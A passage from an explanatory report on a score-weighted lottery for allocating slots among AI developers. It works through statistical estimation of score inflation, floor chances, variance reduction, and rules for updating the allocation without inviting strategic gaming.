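where the sum runs over the winners. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, analyse this formula, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, for draws that select a fixed number of winners with unequal chances. Over many draws, it is right on average as long as every developer has some chance.

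The US tax authority faces a similar choice between finding the worst cases and measuring the overall problem. It audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate total underpayment, and separately audits returns that look suspicious. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the authority's records from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could do both jobs. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, but the resulting estimates of average underpayment were off by 16.4% on average. A lottery that favoured risky returns recovered $41.5 million, and its estimates averaged within 0.4% of the truth.

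The lottery's individual estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 31% compared with 8.8%. Guaranteeing every group of returns a minimum chance of an audit reduced this variation.

Suppose the usual scores in the running example are the ones developers submitted, and that they are inflated as follows. The last row shows what happens if the allocator keeps the slope at 0.02 but gives everyone at least a 10% chance.

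| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (points) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance with a 10% floor | 63.1% | 51.1% | 43.1% | 35.1% | 31.1% | 27.1% | 19.1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Without the floor, A, C and E had chances of 66.5%, 46.5% and 34.5%. If they win, the estimate for the eight developers in the draw is

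(1/0.665 + 2/0.465 + 3/0.345) / 8 ≈ 1.8 points.

The estimate varies from draw to draw, but across all draws it averages 2.5 points, the true average for A to H. A simple average of the winners' inflation would come out at 2.0, because the developers that inflated least win most often.

But the true average for all ten developers is 4.0. Developers I and J inflated their scores the most and have no chance of a slot, so more rounds would not reveal this. Dividing by ten instead of eight would make the estimate worse, because it would treat them as honest.

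A floor chance fixes this, and also helps deter violations when the allocator uses it for enforcement audits. With a 10% floor, the estimate averages the correct 4.0 points. If scores were honest, the floor would reduce the average true score of those chosen from 79.6 to 77.2. A 5% floor would reduce it only to 78.6, but each rare winner would have twice as much influence on the estimate.

### Making the estimate less erratic

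Even with a 10% floor, rare winners make the estimate vary widely. It is 1.6 points when A, C and E win, and 10.8 when B, D and I win. Its standard deviation from one round to the next is 3.6 points, almost as large as the quantity the allocator wants to measure. Keeping the list in score order for the draw helps slightly, because I and J can then never win together.

Statisticians have several ways to make such estimates less variable. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) describes dividing by the sum of the weights 1/*p*ᵢ instead of the number of developers, which introduces some bias but often reduces the overall error. In the draw without a floor, a round won by B, D and H would give an estimate of 8.6 points with the original formula and 3.5 with this one. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (Zong, Zhu and Zou, 2018) instead replaces the smallest chances in the formula with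 a higher minimum, which also adds a little bias but improves accuracy. Neither method provides any information about a developer that can't win.

A better option here is to combine the evaluations with a cheap test of everyone. Skalnes and Oberst describe starting with a rough prediction for every case, then using the detailed results to correct it:

average prediction + (1/*N*) × Σ (*g*ᵢ − prediction for *i*)/*p*ᵢ.

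Suppose a short unpublished test suggests that A to H each inflated their scores by two points and I and J by eight. These predictions average 3.2 points. With the 10% floor, the corrected estimate is 3.4 points if A, C and E win and 5.0 if B, D and I win. The standard deviation falls from 3.6 points to 0.8.

With only ten developers, an allocator could often repeat the full ranking test on all of them and avoid the problem. The weighting is most useful for inflation that only a long evaluation can uncover, such as an incident plan that no employee follows. The weighting also works only if winners accept their slots, because the estimate will be too low if developers with inflated scores withdraw after winning.

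### When to change the rule

The allocator should publish in advance what it will do about each kind of finding, so that developers can't lobby for a different response afterwards. It might use a list like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Hired teams find that gaming costs $0.15 million a point instead of $0.2 million | Lower the slope from 0.02 to 0.015 |
| A slot has become more valuable | Lower the slope in proportion |
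| Inflation is concentrated in one measure | Replace the questions, or reduce that measure's weight |
| Inflation is concentrated among developers that rarely win | Repeat the test on more losers |
| Scores rise before the deadline and fall afterwards | Use an average, or test on unannounced dates |
| Scores bunch above a threshold | Replace the threshold with a gradual slope |

Changing the rule often creates new ways to game it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that which side leads depends on who adapts faster. People respond to the current rule if it stays in place long enough for them to adjust, but if it changes faster than that, they choose their behaviour to influence the next version. The paper cites ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to create an artificial shortage, then returned when fares rose.

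*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies participants that accept a worse result now to mislead a rule-maker that is still learning. Developer H could do this if the allocator promised to halve the slope whenever average inflation reached half a point. Inflating its own score by five points would cost H $1 million, and H would recover $0.875 million through its better chance of a slot in the same round. Halving the slope would then raise H's chance with an honest score from 6.5% to 20.6%, which is worth $1.4 million in every later round.

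The allocator can prevent this by basing the slope on what hired teams spend, which developers don't control. If it uses developers' results, the median is safer than the average because one developer can't move it far. The allocator should also limit changes to the rule, perhaps to once a year at most. It can still replace exposed questions every round, provided the new ones measure the same thing.

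Frequent updates are not always harmful. Zrnic and colleagues find that in one standard prediction method, both sides do better when the participants move first. But their result doesn't cover cases with a fixed number of slots, and an allocator that has promised a particular lottery has more to lose by appearing unpredictable.

### Deciding with ten developers

The half-point trigger is also flawed because an average across ten developers is very noisy. With the test errors assumed earlier, the difference between an honest developer's submitted and repeat scores has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The average difference across ten developers has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the trigger would go off in roughly a third of rounds when nobody had gamed the ranking.

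Combining four rounds would halve that error. But four rounds with the same ten developers are not equivalent to one round with forty, because one company with an unusual model can distort all four. Skalnes and Oberst's margins of error also assume a large and growing population, so an allocator shouldn't apply them to three winners.

The response should therefore depend on how much harm acting on a false alarm would do. An unnecessary repeat test does little harm and provides more evidence, so one suspicious result is enough to justify it. An unnecessary cut in the slope from 0.02 to 0.01 would lower the average true score of those chosen by three points in every round until the allocator reversed it. The allocator should therefore wait to cut the slope until the hired teams' costs and several rounds of repeat tests both support the cut.
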